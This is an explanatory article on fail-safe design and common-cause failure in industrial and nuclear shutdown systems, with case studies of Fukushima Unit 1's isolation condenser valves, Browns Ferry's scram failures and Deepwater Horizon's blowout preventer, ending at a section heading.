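# Fail-Safe Defaults and Common-Cause Failure in Shutdown Systems When the Design Changes

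## What does it mean for a shutdown system to fail safe?

A shutdown system stops a machine or a plant when something goes wrong. Refineries, railways, power stations and oil platforms all depend on one. The system itself can break or lose power, so engineers decide beforehand what should happen if it does. IDC's *Energize to Trip* (2009), a newsletter for engineers, uses the emergency-stop button on a motor as an example. The motor loses power and stops if someone presses the button or if the button's cable breaks.

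A shutdown system is fail-safe if the faults engineers expect lead to the safe state, the condition the plant should reach when something goes wrong. A component's fail direction is the state it moves to when it loses power, signal or function. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2003), a standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, defines fail-safe by the loss of "activation energy" and excludes internal instrument failures from its scope. The safe state also depends on the plant. Stopping a motor is harmless if it drives a conveyor, but perhaps not if it drives a cooling pump. Rebuilding the plant can therefore make a default outdated even if every component still works.

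### Control and protection

Most process plants have two sets of instruments, a control system and a protection system. The control system holds temperatures, pressures and levels near the values the operators want. Companies install it mainly for economic reasons, according to HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator). The protection system usually takes no action, but when a measurement crosses a set limit, it shuts equipment down or starts something such as emergency cooling. This automatic action is called a trip.

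*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides a protection system into sensors, a logic solver and final elements, which are the valves, pumps and switches that act on the plant. In one example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank, and the logic solver compares the reading with a shutdown limit set somewhat above the alarm limit. If the reading exceeds the shutdown limit, the logic solver switches off the signal to a solenoid valve, a small valve worked by an electromagnet, and the main shutdown valve closes.

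The protection system is kept separate from the control system because it often has to deal with a fault in the control system. HSE tells its assessors to count a control failure as part of how an accident begins, and to reject any claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Operators are a weak substitute for a protection system. HSE's typical figure is that a person fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over training and alarm design. The American reactor rules, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, require that the failure of any single control component leave a complete protection system intact.

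These systems are not always kept separate. Lundteigen notes that two shutdown systems on an offshore platform may share a valve for practical reasons, as long as each has its own solenoid to operate it. Railway signalling has no separate control system. Where the failure of any normal operation could immediately endanger people, engineers have to build the whole control system to the standard of a safety system.

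### Two circuits for one alarm

A protection system may go a year or more without being needed, and a fault can stay hidden all that time. *Fail-safe Design*, a chapter of All About Circuits' online electronics textbook, uses a building's fire alarm with four switches to show how the wiring determines whether a fault is noticed. In the obvious circuit, the switches are normally open and wired in parallel, and closing any one of them sends current to the siren. If the wire to the second switch breaks, that switch stops working, and without regular tests nobody will know until there is a fire. This is an energize-to-trip design, meaning that the trip needs power or a signal, so losing power disables it.

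The other circuit reverses the logic. The switches are normally closed and connected one after another in a single loop. Current through the loop energizes a relay, an electrically operated switch that keeps the siren off. If somebody opens a switch or a wire in the loop breaks, the relay loses power and turns the siren on. This design is called de-energize-to-trip because losing power causes the trip. A broken wire in the loop now causes a false alarm, which is a nuisance but alerts the staff that something needs repair. However, the siren still needs power to sound, so a break in its branch of the circuit disables it without raising an alarm. *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides by the British safety consultants Foord and Howard, makes the same point about industrial plants, noting that some de-energize-to-trip systems contain energize-to-trip elements.

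The second circuit is better only because broken connections are more common than unwanted ones. Foord and Howard reproduce figures for relays in which 80% of failures leave the contacts open, 10% are in the coil and 10% are short circuits across the contacts. The first two kinds, 90% of failures, interrupt the current and so cause a trip in the de-energizing design. The design gives no protection against the short circuits, which can keep current flowing when it should stop.

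Valves get the same property from a spring. Compressed air or an electromagnet holds the valve in one position against the spring. When the air or current is lost, the spring pushes the valve back. The spring already stores the energy for the safety action, so the valve can act without any outside supply.

### Which way should the valve go?

Whether a valve is fail-safe depends on what flows through it, so an engineer can't tell by examining the valve alone. In a burner with a water-cooled casing, for example, one valve may feed fuel to the burner and another feed water to the casing, with the same compressed air supply operating both. If the air fails, the fuel valve should close to put out the fire, and the water valve should open to keep cooling the hot casing. The casing would lose its cooling if both valves closed, and the fire would keep burning with the fuel valve wide open if both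 opened. Manufacturers can supply a valve that air opens and a spring closes, which suits the fuel, or one that air closes and a spring opens, which suits the water.

The Los Alamos standard sets out how to find that answer. The analyst lists the possible faults of each component and traces the effect of each one through to the final valve and the process. The analyst takes the safe direction for the quantity in question from the plant's hazard analysis. For temperature and pressure, this is usually downward. The analyst then identifies the motive force that drives each component (electricity, air or hydraulic pressure) and determines how losing it would affect both the component and the loop's final output. Finally, the analyst does the same for the control signal, which includes any command, alarm or data that the loop needs to start, stop or continue an operation.

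Tracing a fault only partway gives wrong answers, as LANL shows with a heat exchanger that must not get too hot. The temperature transmitter sends a higher air pressure for a higher temperature. If its signal line fails and the pressure drops, the controller responds as it would to a cold exchanger and adds heat. The high-temperature alarm stays silent because it uses the same signal. A second alarm for low signals would catch a sudden loss, but a gradual one would let the controller slowly raise the temperature with no warning. LANL prefers a transmitter that works in reverse, so that a lost signal counts as a high temperature. It also recommends a separate alarm connected directly to the sensor to guard against gradual signal loss.

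In the drawing for this example, the valve should close on loss of air if steam heats the exchanger, and open if a refrigerant cools it. If a plant converted the exchanger from steam to refrigerant but kept the old valve, normal control would run backwards at first, because a rise in temperature would reduce the cooling. A technician could fix that in minutes by reversing the controller's settings, and the exchanger would then run properly for years. But if the air failed, the valve would still close and stop the cooling.

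Choosing the direction in which each valve fails does not determine what the whole plant will do. In Plant Engineering's *Power fail-safe state*, the engineer Robert Henderson describes a boiler run by several independent controllers. A brief dip in the power supply reset some of them to their safe states while the others kept running normally, and this mixture damaged the boiler. Controllers may also create a hazard when power returns, by restarting in a combination nobody intended. Henderson's usual rule is to leave everything in its power-off state until an operator or a separate safety system has confirmed that all is well. HSE likewise advises against self-resetting trips unless there is a good justification for them.

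### Two ways to be wrong

A protection system can fail to act when the plant needs it, which is a failure on demand, or act when the plant doesn't need it, which is a spurious trip. De-energize-to-trip designs reduce failures on demand partly by accepting more spurious trips, since a broken wire stops the plant.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, classes spurious trips as "safe failures". That is often right, but Lundteigen and Rausand give several reasons for caution in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. A plant that has stopped must start again, and start-up is riskier than steady running. Stopping and starting also put extra stress on equipment. Repeated false alarms make the people who work with the system trust it less. Some spurious trips are dangerous in themselves, such as an airbag inflating while the car is moving, or the outlet valve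 closing on a separator, the vessel that splits the flow from an oil platform's wells.

For these reasons engineers sometimes choose energize-to-trip on purpose. All About Circuits gives the example of large circuit breakers on the electricity grid. A breaker that opened whenever its control wiring broke could black out hospitals and water works, so power engineers generally require a live signal to open it. The drawback is that an undetected break in the wiring may keep the breaker shut during a real fault. IDC also cites fire-fighting systems that would drench an offshore installation or a public building if triggered by a broken wire, and aircraft refuelling points, where emergency-stop cables break so often that constant trips would be intolerable.

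Engineers can reduce the weaknesses of energize-to-trip designs. Small test pulses sent down the line reveal a broken wire at once, and a battery lasts longer in a circuit that draws little current until it trips. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, permits the design, and the consultancy Kenexis notes that the 2016 edition relaxed an earlier requirement for supplementary power supplies. Foord and Howard conclude that energize-to-trip can work but gives engineers more chances to get it wrong. Dave Macdonald, the safety specialist who wrote IDC's account, would also start from de-energize-to-trip and depart from it only because of a practical obstacle or severe cost. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements of accident rates, but none of them treats either design as right everywhere.

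A component can also stay in its current state when a failure occurs. Ed Marszal of Kenexis told the trade magazine Control Global that he would set controllers to hold the last valid output when signals are lost on a plant's data network, so that the plant trips only for an actual demand. This approach assumes that no real demand will arrive while the signal is missing, or that something else will respond if one does.

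### Redundancy, voting and diversity

Redundancy, which means having more than one component able to do the same job, helps with both kinds of error, but how much it helps with each depends on how the components vote. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter, explains this with two shut-off valves in a row on a pipeline. The pair is one-out-of-two for stopping a leak, because either valve is enough, and two-out-of-two for keeping the oil flowing, because both must stay open. Adding the second valve therefore makes a leak easier to stop but also makes the flow easier to interrupt by mistake.

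Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule that a system that needs *k* of its *n* channels to call for a trip can still trip with *n* − *k* channels dead, and will not trip on *k* − 1 false signals. The table applies this rule to four arrangements. Its percentages are based on channels that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of being dead when needed and a 1% chance of giving a false signal in some period.

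| Channels that must call for a trip | Dead channels it survives | False signals it survives | Chance of missing a real demand | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | 0 | 1 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 1 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it is less likely than a single channel to miss a real demand or to trip the plant falsely, though it needs three instruments. Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas for the rate of spurious trips show how large the reduction in false trips can look. Suppose each channel gives a false signal once in ten years and a repair takes eight hours. Three channels voting one-out-of-three would trip the plant falsely about every three years. If failures are independent, the same channels voting two-out-of-three would do so about once in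 18,000 years. That last figure is too optimistic to plan on because it leaves out causes that strike several channels together, which the full formula covers in a separate term.

Three identical sensors on one power supply are redundant, but a single blown fuse can disable them all. Independence means that whatever disables one channel leaves the others working. HSE's measures for it include separate cables, routes, utilities and maintenance procedures. Diversity means doing the same job by different means, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat all of them. *Engineered Safety Features Systems* (2015), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide for reviewing emergency equipment, describes one form in which the protection system measures two different quantities, either of which can reveal the accident if the instruments for the other are wrong. The reactor rules apply the same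 idea to the machinery. They call for two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different principles, and only one has to use control rods. Diversity helps against shared flaws, but HSE warns that it does nothing against random wear in individual parts.

### When "off" is not safe

All of this assumes that a safe state exists and that the plant can reach it. IDC's counterexample is a jumbo jet at 32,000 feet with 500 passengers aboard. Cutting the power would not make it safe, because the aircraft has to keep flying, and its safety systems have to keep working, until it lands.

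Chemical plants can be in a similar position. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power or isolating a vessel, from active ones, which the system must carry out or sustain. A reaction that generates its own heat may need stirring, cooling water and a supply of inhibitor, a chemical that slows it down, and losing any one of them may start a runaway. Active protection depends on the plant's utilities, so a single power failure can both start a runaway and disable the protection against it. Nuclear reactors need both kinds of protection, because the fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops. American rules require a system that can carry this heat away after the loss of either off-site or on-site power, even if one other component also fails.

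Some designs could not meet a rule that simply required every protection system to fail into a safe state. General Design Criterion 23, in the same American rules, allows an alternative. If a protection system becomes disconnected, loses energy such as electric power or instrument air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation, it must "fail into a safe state" or into one "demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis".

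The first option suits equipment that only has to let go, while the second allows for equipment that has to do something. NRC's review guide lists Criterion 23 among the requirements for the circuits that start emergency core cooling and seal the containment, the leak-tight structure around the reactor. Designers could make such a circuit start the cooling pumps whenever it lost power, but an unneeded start may itself do harm, and the pumps would not run if they had lost power too. A designer may instead leave the pumps idle when the circuit loses power and show that the plant remains acceptable, for instance because a second channel with its own supply will start another set. The rules are similar for the automatic valves in pipes that pass through the containment wall. On losing power, these valves must take the position "that provides greater safety", but the rules do not define that position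 as closed.

Criterion 23 does not list the bases that count. The applicant has to define one and prove that it is met, so the second option depends on the quality of the applicant's analysis. The wording may also change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal to rewrite core parts of the licensing rules, with the commission's review of a final version due around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Under the present text, a demonstration covers the plant that the applicant analysed, with its particular pumps, valves and power supplies. If the owner later changes one of these, the analysis may no longer show that the protection circuit's fail direction is acceptable, even if the circuit itself has not changed.

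## Why do systems designed to fail safe still fail dangerously?

A shutdown system can fail in the direction its designers chose and still leave the plant in danger. Designers choose that direction with a particular fault in mind, such as a burst pipe or a loss of air supply. A different fault may call for the opposite direction, or may stop the equipment halfway. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in 2011, valves on a cooling system closed as if a pipe had burst, when the reactor was about to need that system.

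### A cooling system with no pumps

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi was a boiling-water reactor, in which cooling water boils around the fuel and the steam drives a turbine. If the reactor could not send steam to the turbine, two isolation condensers, A and B, could remove its heat. Each was a tank of water with tubes running through it. Steam rose from the reactor into the tubes, condensed and ran back as water, so the circulation needed no pumps. The water in the tank slowly heated up, boiled and escaped to the air as steam. Under the emergency procedures of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a tank could go about six hours without a refill.

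The pipes to and from the tanks passed through the containment wall, and a break outside it would have released radioactive steam. The supply and return pipes therefore each had two motor-driven valves, one on either side of the wall. Closing either valve sealed a pipe, but the condenser ran only with all four open. If each valve independently has a 1% chance of being stuck in the wrong position, at least one pipe fails to seal about 0.02% of the time, while the condenser fails to run about 3.9% of the time. The layout made sealing more reliable than cooling even before anyone chose which way the valves would fail.

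The system also defaulted to sealing when it failed. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the government's investigation committee, explains the logic. A detection circuit carried a steady direct current (DC) from the plant's battery-backed supply. Sensors compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe. If the pipe broke, steam would rush through and widen the difference, and the circuit would cut its own current. A relay would then drop out and complete a second circuit, which sent power to the valve motors and drove the valves shut. Losing the DC supply also stopped the current, so when the plant could no longer detect a broken pipe, the valves closed as if there were one.

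The detection circuit was de-energize-to-trip, but the valves were energize-to-trip because they had motors and no closing spring. If every circuit had lost power at once, all eight valves would have stayed where they were. They could close only if the detection circuit lost power first and the motors kept theirs for the 15 to 30 seconds a valve took to close. The motors outside the containment ran on DC, while those inside ran on alternating current (AC) because AC motors better withstand the heat and pressure of an accident.

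Sealing was a reasonable default for the fault the designers had in mind. If a pipe broke while the other cooling systems had power, the plant could do without a condenser. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), a subcommittee record that does not represent the Council's official opinion, notes that Japanese guidance since 1977 had required cooling only through a "short" power loss, which in practice meant 30 minutes or less. TEPCO told the subcommittee that it had never planned for losing AC and DC power together.

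### The order in which the power failed

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The reactor shut down automatically, the outside power supply failed and the emergency diesel generators started. At 14:52 rising reactor pressure started both condensers. They cooled the reactor quickly, and the operators stopped them at 15:03. TEPCO says the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, while operators told a commission of Japan's parliament that they were checking for a leak. The operators then used condenser A alone, opening and closing valve 3A on its return pipe three times to control the pressure. They closed it for the last time at 15:34, and about three minutes later seawater had flooded the electrical rooms. Condenser A was already off when the flooding cut the power, and the automatic closure determined how hard it would be to turn back on.

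*Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, examines the next minute in detail. A recorder stored readings once a minute, the last at 15:36:59. By then condenser B's inner valves had lost AC power, but condenser A's still had it. Outer valves 2A and 2B still showed as open, so the detection circuits probably still had current. The regulator concluded that B's inner valves lost motor power before any signal to close arrived, and most likely stayed open. Whether A's inner valves stayed open depends on whether the AC or DC supply failed first after 15:36:59, and there is no record of the order.

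The Diet commission rejected the scenario in which DC power failed while AC power remained, because AC power charges the batteries. The Nuclear Regulation Authority answered that the charger feeds the DC circuits through a panel, and that flooding the panel would cut them off even with AC power available. Its staff found no trace of water in the room that powered the relays, but TEPCO's check on the evening of the accident had found water in the basement room that powered the detection circuits. This makes the scenario possible and fairly likely. Investigators cannot determine the timing because contaminated water has kept them out of the basement.

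| Valves | Position and motor supply | Just before the power failed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, 4A | Inside, AC | Open | Disputed: partly open or almost closed |
| 2A | Outside, DC | Open | Closed automatically; operators reopened it at 18:18 |
| 3A | Outside, DC | Closed by operators at 15:34 | Opened 18:18, closed 18:25, opened 21:30 |
| 1B, 4B | Inside, AC | Open | Probably stayed open |
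| 2B | Outside, DC | Open | Closed automatically; inspectors found it closed |
| 3B | Outside, DC | Closed by operators at 15:03 | Stayed closed |

### What the operators could see

The control room's lights, alarms and valve-position lamps went out. The operators could not remember whether they had left valve 3A open or closed. Their emergency procedures assumed working instruments. According to the government committee, nobody on the shift realised at that point that losing control power would have closed the valves. None of them had ever seen the condenser run, and TEPCO's regular tests moved the valves one at a time so that no steam would flow.

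At 16:42 a water-level gauge started working again for 14 minutes, during which the level fell by 60 centimetres. Engineers in the site's emergency centre calculated that the top of the fuel would be exposed in about an hour. The level should not have fallen like that with a condenser working, but no one in the emergency centre or at TEPCO's headquarters concluded that the condenser had failed. Operators in the control room did begin to suspect the condenser and got a diesel fire pump ready. Around 17:50 a team on its way to check the condenser's tank turned back at the door of the reactor building because of the radiation.

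Some DC power returned at 18:18, perhaps because wet batteries had dried out, and two green lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators knew that 2A should have been open, so they now suspected that the automatic closure had occurred. They opened both valves from the control panel and went outside to look for steam. The vents were on the far side of the building, but the operators saw a little steam above the roof, and then it stopped.

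They thought this might mean that the inner valves, whose lamps were still dark, were closed, or that the tank was running out of water. If the tank was low, uncooled steam could burst the tubes and escape to the open air. At 18:25 the operators closed valve 3A again, doing by hand what the circuit had done automatically. Three hours later, they had read that the tank could go for hours without a refill, and the fire pump was running and could refill it if necessary. The lamp for valve 3A was also fading, and they feared losing the chance to open it. They opened it at 21:30 and heard steam only briefly.

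The emergency centre had heard about the 18:18 opening but did not take in the 18:25 closing. Its staff still believed that Unit 1 had cooling and worried more about Unit 2. According to the Science Council of Japan, the site's director recognised at about 23:50, eight hours after the wave, that the condenser was not working.

### How much cooling was left?

All the accounts rely on the water gauges on the two tanks. In October 2011 condenser A's tank was 65% full and condenser B's was 85% full, against a normal level of about 80%, and nobody had refilled either. Condenser B had run for only 11 minutes. Condenser A's tank held roughly 100 cubic metres and had lost about 15% of that, or about 15 tonnes of water. At the rated flow of 100 tonnes of steam an hour, that loss corresponds to about ten minutes of operation.

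TEPCO's *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011) concluded that tank A lost this water after the tsunami. The temperature chart shows the water only just reaching 100°C as the wave arrived, so little could have boiled away earlier. Some steam must have flowed through the tubes later, so valves 1A and 4A could not have been fully closed. Another sign was that on 24 March, when instruments were working again, the return pipe of condenser A was at about 140°C and that of condenser B at 38°C. TEPCO still judged that the condenser had provided little cooling, and suggested that hydrogen from the overheated fuel had collected in the tubes.

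The government committee started from the same gauge reading but gave more weight to how little water the condenser had lost. A condenser cooling such a hot reactor would have boiled off far more, so the committee thought the inner valves had stuck at small openings when their power failed partway through closing. The Science Council of Japan, drawing on work by the country's Atomic Energy Society, describes the valves as "almost completely closed" and says the condenser was not working at all. The Diet commission blamed hydrogen for the condenser's failure and denied that the automatic closure had contributed. As of October 2014, the Nuclear Regulation Authority considered the position of the two valves unknown and wanted more analysis.

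These accounts all agree that condenser A provided little cooling after the wave, but they disagree about what obstructed it. The tank level cannot settle the question, because a nearly closed valve and a tube full of hydrogen would both have left most of the water in the tank.

TEPCO's later study, *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1*, simulates what would have happened if the operators had left valve 3A open at 18:25 and the condenser had started properly. In the simulation, the water had already dropped to the top of the fuel by about 18:00. The condenser could remove heat and return condensed steam, but it could not replace the water the reactor had lost, so the fuel kept heating up. Its zirconium casing then reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. By about 19:05, some 20 kilograms of hydrogen had blocked the condenser's tubes and reduced the cooling to almost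 nothing. The reactor vessel failed later than in the model without the condenser, but the accident was otherwise much the same.

TEPCO has an interest in finding that its operators' decision made little difference. But the simulation assumes that the inner valves let the steam through, which favors the condenser, and cooling still fails within the hour. If the simulation is right, the condenser could have made a large difference only in the two and a half hours before 18:00, when the operators did not know that the valves had closed and had no power to move them.

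### Would valves that stay put have done better?

Units 2 to 6 had a different emergency system, a pump driven by the reactor's steam. Its valves stayed in position when they lost power, which engineers call "fail-as-is". In Unit 2, this pump ran for about 70 hours after the tsunami, though nobody could control it. The Science Council of Japan argues that Unit 1's condenser would have kept working for about eight hours if its valves had been fail-as-is, and that this would have delayed the meltdown.

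The argument leaves out valve 3A, which the operators had closed at 15:34, according to the same record. A fail-as-is design would have left it closed. Fail-as-is valves would still have helped, because condenser A would have had only one closed valve, outside the containment, instead of up to four. But someone would have had to know that the valve was closed and find a way to open it.

Unit 2's pump was running by luck when the unit lost its last power. It had stopped automatically at 15:28 because the water level was high, and the operators restarted it at 15:39, about two minutes before the power failed. If the power had failed five minutes sooner, the same valves would have kept the pump off. A fail-as-is valve stays in the position it was in when it lost power, so its position depends on what the plant happened to be doing just before. It also won't close to isolate a pipe that really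 has broken.

Condenser B may have been the better chance. Its tank was almost untouched and its inner valves were probably open, so only the two outer valves needed opening. According to the Science Council of Japan, the Atomic Energy Society's analysis found that a portable battery might have opened them. But the control room had no spare batteries. By late afternoon the recovery team had found four 6-volt batteries and two 12-volt ones from buses. Connected in series, these would have supplied 48 volts, but the valves' supply was 125 volts. The team used the batteries for the water-level gauge.

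Neither failure direction suits both a broken pipe and a long blackout. The circuit also had a more basic weakness, because it used the same signal, the absence of current, for both a broken pipe and a dead detector. With separate signals, the designers could have chosen a failure direction for each condition.

### When the supply fades

Power at Fukushima failed in stages, and designers can also go wrong by assuming that a supply is either on or off. The control rods of a boiling-water reactor enter from below, so gravity cannot drop them in. High-pressure water under a piston pushes each rod up during a scram, the rapid insertion of all the rods. Compressed air normally holds the scram valves closed. To scram the reactor, the protection system cuts the current to a set of solenoid valves, which release the air, and the scram valves open. Losing the current or the air should also open the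 scram valves, so this looks like a model de-energize-to-trip design.

During a scram, each piston pushes the water above it into the scram discharge volume, a set of pipes that many rods share and that should be empty beforehand. If the pipes are full of water, the pistons cannot complete their stroke and the rods stop partway. This happened in June 1980 at Browns Ferry 3, a reactor in Alabama, when the operators scrammed it during a routine shutdown. Of its 185 rods, 76 failed to insert fully because poor drainage had left water in the pipes. The operators needed several more attempts over about 15 minutes to insert them all.

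*Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) includes the failure of the 76 rods among its examples of failures with a shared cause, and puts "independent" in quotation marks when describing the rods. Each rod had its own piston and valves, but they all needed the same pipes to be empty.

A slow loss of air pressure could also fill those pipes with water and prevent a scram. A sudden loss would open the valves and send the rods in. But if the pressure fell slowly, some valves could begin to leak, and water would trickle into the discharge volume while most of the rods stayed out of the core. By the time the pressure was low enough for a scram, the pipes might have no room for more water.

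Wyman and Johnson explain that the designers had assumed the air would simply bleed off and had not dealt adequately with a partial failure. The designers had also assumed that the voltage would drop to zero, but it could instead run too low or too high. A solenoid may neither hold nor release properly at low voltage, and it may overheat at high voltage. Engineers had already modified the electrical supply because of this concern, but the same flaw remained in the air supply.

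The two engineers concluded that "the design did not truly rely on fail-safe principles", because it depended on several features outside the safety system. One was the air system, which its designers had classed as unrelated to safety. The belief that the scram was fail-safe probably encouraged this. If losing the air is harmless, there seems to be little reason to monitor the air supply or build it to a high standard. But that reasoning holds only when the loss is complete and sudden. The heat exchanger in the Los Alamos standard had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

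One remedy is to turn a partial loss of air pressure into a complete one by tripping the reactor as soon as the pressure falls below a set limit, while the discharge volume still has room. Another is to monitor the water level in the pipes. All owners of boiling-water reactors took some action after these events, but the new level instruments had shared faults of their own. At one plant, the discharge volume filled after a scram without triggering the expected alarms. Each of the plant's four channels had an ultrasonic sensor on the outside of the pipe, and the installers had not coupled the sensors to the metal properly. Badly routed cables, poor sensor positions and interference between the channels made the problem worse. Other types of instrument responded too slowly.

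### Stopping takes energy

Even after a complete loss of power, a spring or some other store of energy has to move the parts. Wyman and Johnson describe the HFA relay, which many American reactors used in their protection systems. Most of these relays sat in tight enclosures and carried current continuously. Some of their coil spools cracked or melted, and vaporised insulation settled on the moving parts and the contacts. When the current stopped, the affected relays did not change position. The constant current that a de-energize-to-trip circuit depends on probably helped to damage them. At Salem, in New Jersey, the reactor's trip breakers stuck because their springs were too weak to move unlubricated pivots.

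Some shutdown devices need far more force than a small spring can supply. A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves on the seabed, on top of an oil well. Its blind shear ram, used as a last resort, is a pair of hydraulically driven blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. On the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, an automatic function was meant to close this ram if the preventer lost electric power, communications and hydraulic supply from the rig. An explosion could cut all three at once.

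Like Fukushima's condenser valves, the function was triggered by a loss but needed stored energy to finish. Batteries in two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, had to power solenoid valves, which released pressurised fluid from tanks on the seabed. Either pod could close the ram on its own. The explosion on 20 April killed 11 people and cut the connections to the rig, so the conditions for the automatic function were probably met that night.

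The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2014 that both pods had wiring faults. In the blue pod, a wiring error had drained a battery, so the pod could not operate the ram. The yellow pod had a critical solenoid valve with one of its two coils wired backwards. If both coils had been powered, they would have worked against each other and the valve would have stayed shut. The Board concluded that a second fault had offset this one. A weak battery probably left one coil without power, so the other could open the valve alone.

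On this account, the ram closed on the night of the explosion but did not seal the well. The Board found that pressure inside the drill pipe had buckled it and pushed it off centre, so the blades damaged the pipe without cutting it cleanly. Other investigators think the ram closed two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it, which would mean the yellow pod did not close it. Either way, one pod was dead and the other could work only because a battery was flat.

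In each of these cases, the designers had planned for a simpler fault than the one that occurred. They had considered a burst pipe at a plant that still had power, air pressure that fell straight to zero, and a severed cable above working batteries and a straight drill pipe. An analyst who asks only what happens when each supply is lost will conclude that all three systems fail safe. The analyst will find the dangerous failures by also asking what happens at half pressure, what happens if the supplies fail in a different order, and which parts might already be broken.

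## How far does surviving any single failure protect a shutdown system?

If a valve had stuck on one of Fukushima's two isolation condensers, the other could still have cooled the reactor, but the flood cut the power to both. American reactor rules address failures like the stuck valve with the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job after any one credible component failure. Designers usually meet it by installing duplicates. The safety that duplicates add depends on how often they fail together, which the criterion does not require anyone to estimate.

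### The rule and its exceptions

The criterion is in the same appendix of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing regulations as General Design Criterion 23. The appendix defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. Several failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure. A system meets the criterion if it can still perform its safety functions after the failure of any one active component, such as a pump, or any one passive component, such as a pipe. In *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, Taylor (1994), then the NRC's executive director for operations, lists protection systems, residual heat removal and emergency core cooling among the systems that must meet the criterion.

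According to NRC slides, the analyst first names the safety function and the protective actions that can achieve it, then identifies the groups of equipment that are sufficient for the job. If the groups are independent, one failure can disable only one of them. Where the analyst cannot establish independence, a systematic search has to show that no potential failure violates the single-failure criterion. The analysis must also assume that the failure occurs in addition to the accident. If a cooling pipe breaks, for example, the applicant may count only the emergency cooling equipment that remains after the most damaging single failure.

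An emergency cooling system might have two pumps, each large enough alone and each with its own diesel generator, that both draw water through one motor-operated valve. The system can lose a pump or a generator and still work, but if the valve fails to open, neither pump gets water. The designer could add a second valve in parallel, or leave the existing valve open and lock out its power, because the NRC lets reviewers treat such a valve as passive. The system then passes the single-failure test with the same valve, as long as nobody needs to close it.

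The NRC adopted the criterion without calculating how likely each failure was, but its staff never asked applicants to assume every conceivable failure. SECY-77-439, a 1977 staff paper to the commissioners, limited the analysis to components with a credible chance of failing. It also defined two kinds of failure for systems that carry fluids. In an active failure, a component that has to move does not move when needed (a pump does not start) or moves when it should not (a motor-operated valve opens by itself). A passive failure is a leak from the pipes and casings that hold the fluid, or a mechanical fault that obstructs the flow.

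Reviewers assume an active failure from the start of an accident. They treat passive failures more leniently, because the staff judged from licensing experience since 1969 that most types were too unlikely to assume in addition to the accident. For emergency core cooling, reviewers consider a passive failure only during the long phase when the system recirculates its water. For electrical systems, designers must consider the failure of any component, active or passive.

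The regulation does not specify when a fluid system must withstand a passive failure, and a footnote lists the conditions as "under development". That was already the case when Taylor wrote in 1994, and Doane (2019) quotes the same footnote in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation Block Valves*.

### Why a moving valve counted as passive

A check valve lets water flow in one direction only. Higher upstream pressure pushes it open, and it closes when the flow reverses, without a motor or signal. Since it has to move to work, its failure to move should be an active failure under the 1977 definition. The same paper nevertheless listed it as a passive failure, extending the term to some parts that move but seldom fail. Doane acknowledges the apparent conflict and explains that the staff had long experience with simple check valves and thought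 such a failure too unlikely to be credible.

Other bodies classed the valves differently. An American nuclear standard called the failure active. A paper from the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that practice varied between countries, and compared failure rates for valves that operators test about once a year. Check valves were closer to active components (3 to 30 failures per million hours) than to passive ones (1 to 10 per billion hours). If tests are a year apart, a hidden fault lasts about six months on average. A component would therefore be out of action between 1% and 12% of the time at the active rates, and less than 0.005% of the time at the passive rates.

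The classification mattered more in the early 1990s, when Westinghouse proposed the AP600 and General Electric proposed the simplified boiling-water reactor. Their safety systems had no pumps and relied on gravity, differences in water density and stored energy. In an older plant, pump pressure can force a sticking check valve open, but water draining from a tank under its own weight may not push hard enough.

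Taylor therefore proposed treating check valves in these passive safety systems as active components. A designer could exempt a particular valve by showing, from tests or operating records of similar valves in similar conditions, that it would fail no more than about once in 10,000 years. At the failure rates for active components, a valve would fail every 4 to 38 years, so an ordinary record would not be enough to justify an exemption. Taylor's example of a valve that might qualify is one at the outlet of an accumulator, a tank of pressurized water. As the reactor's pressure falls, the pressure difference eventually becomes large enough to force the valve open.

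The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, objected that well-designed check valves would be extremely reliable. Taylor pointed out that this was inconsistent with the institute's earlier endorsement of the standard that classed them as active. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, supported the change in a letter that Taylor (1994) answered in *Draft Commission Paper*. The NRC commissioners approved the change unanimously. One of them, de Planque (1994), voting on *Policy and Technical Issues*, cautioned that a design that allows for check valve failures may be less reliable overall in some situations, because the extra equipment makes it more complex and adds new ways to fail.

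The same model of valve could thus need a backup in the new reactors but not in the old ones, because the surrounding design determined how much force was available to open it. NRC staff cited the 1994 paper again in 2019, when they argued that a new spring-operated valve in NuScale's small reactor was an active component.

### Counting failures or estimating risk

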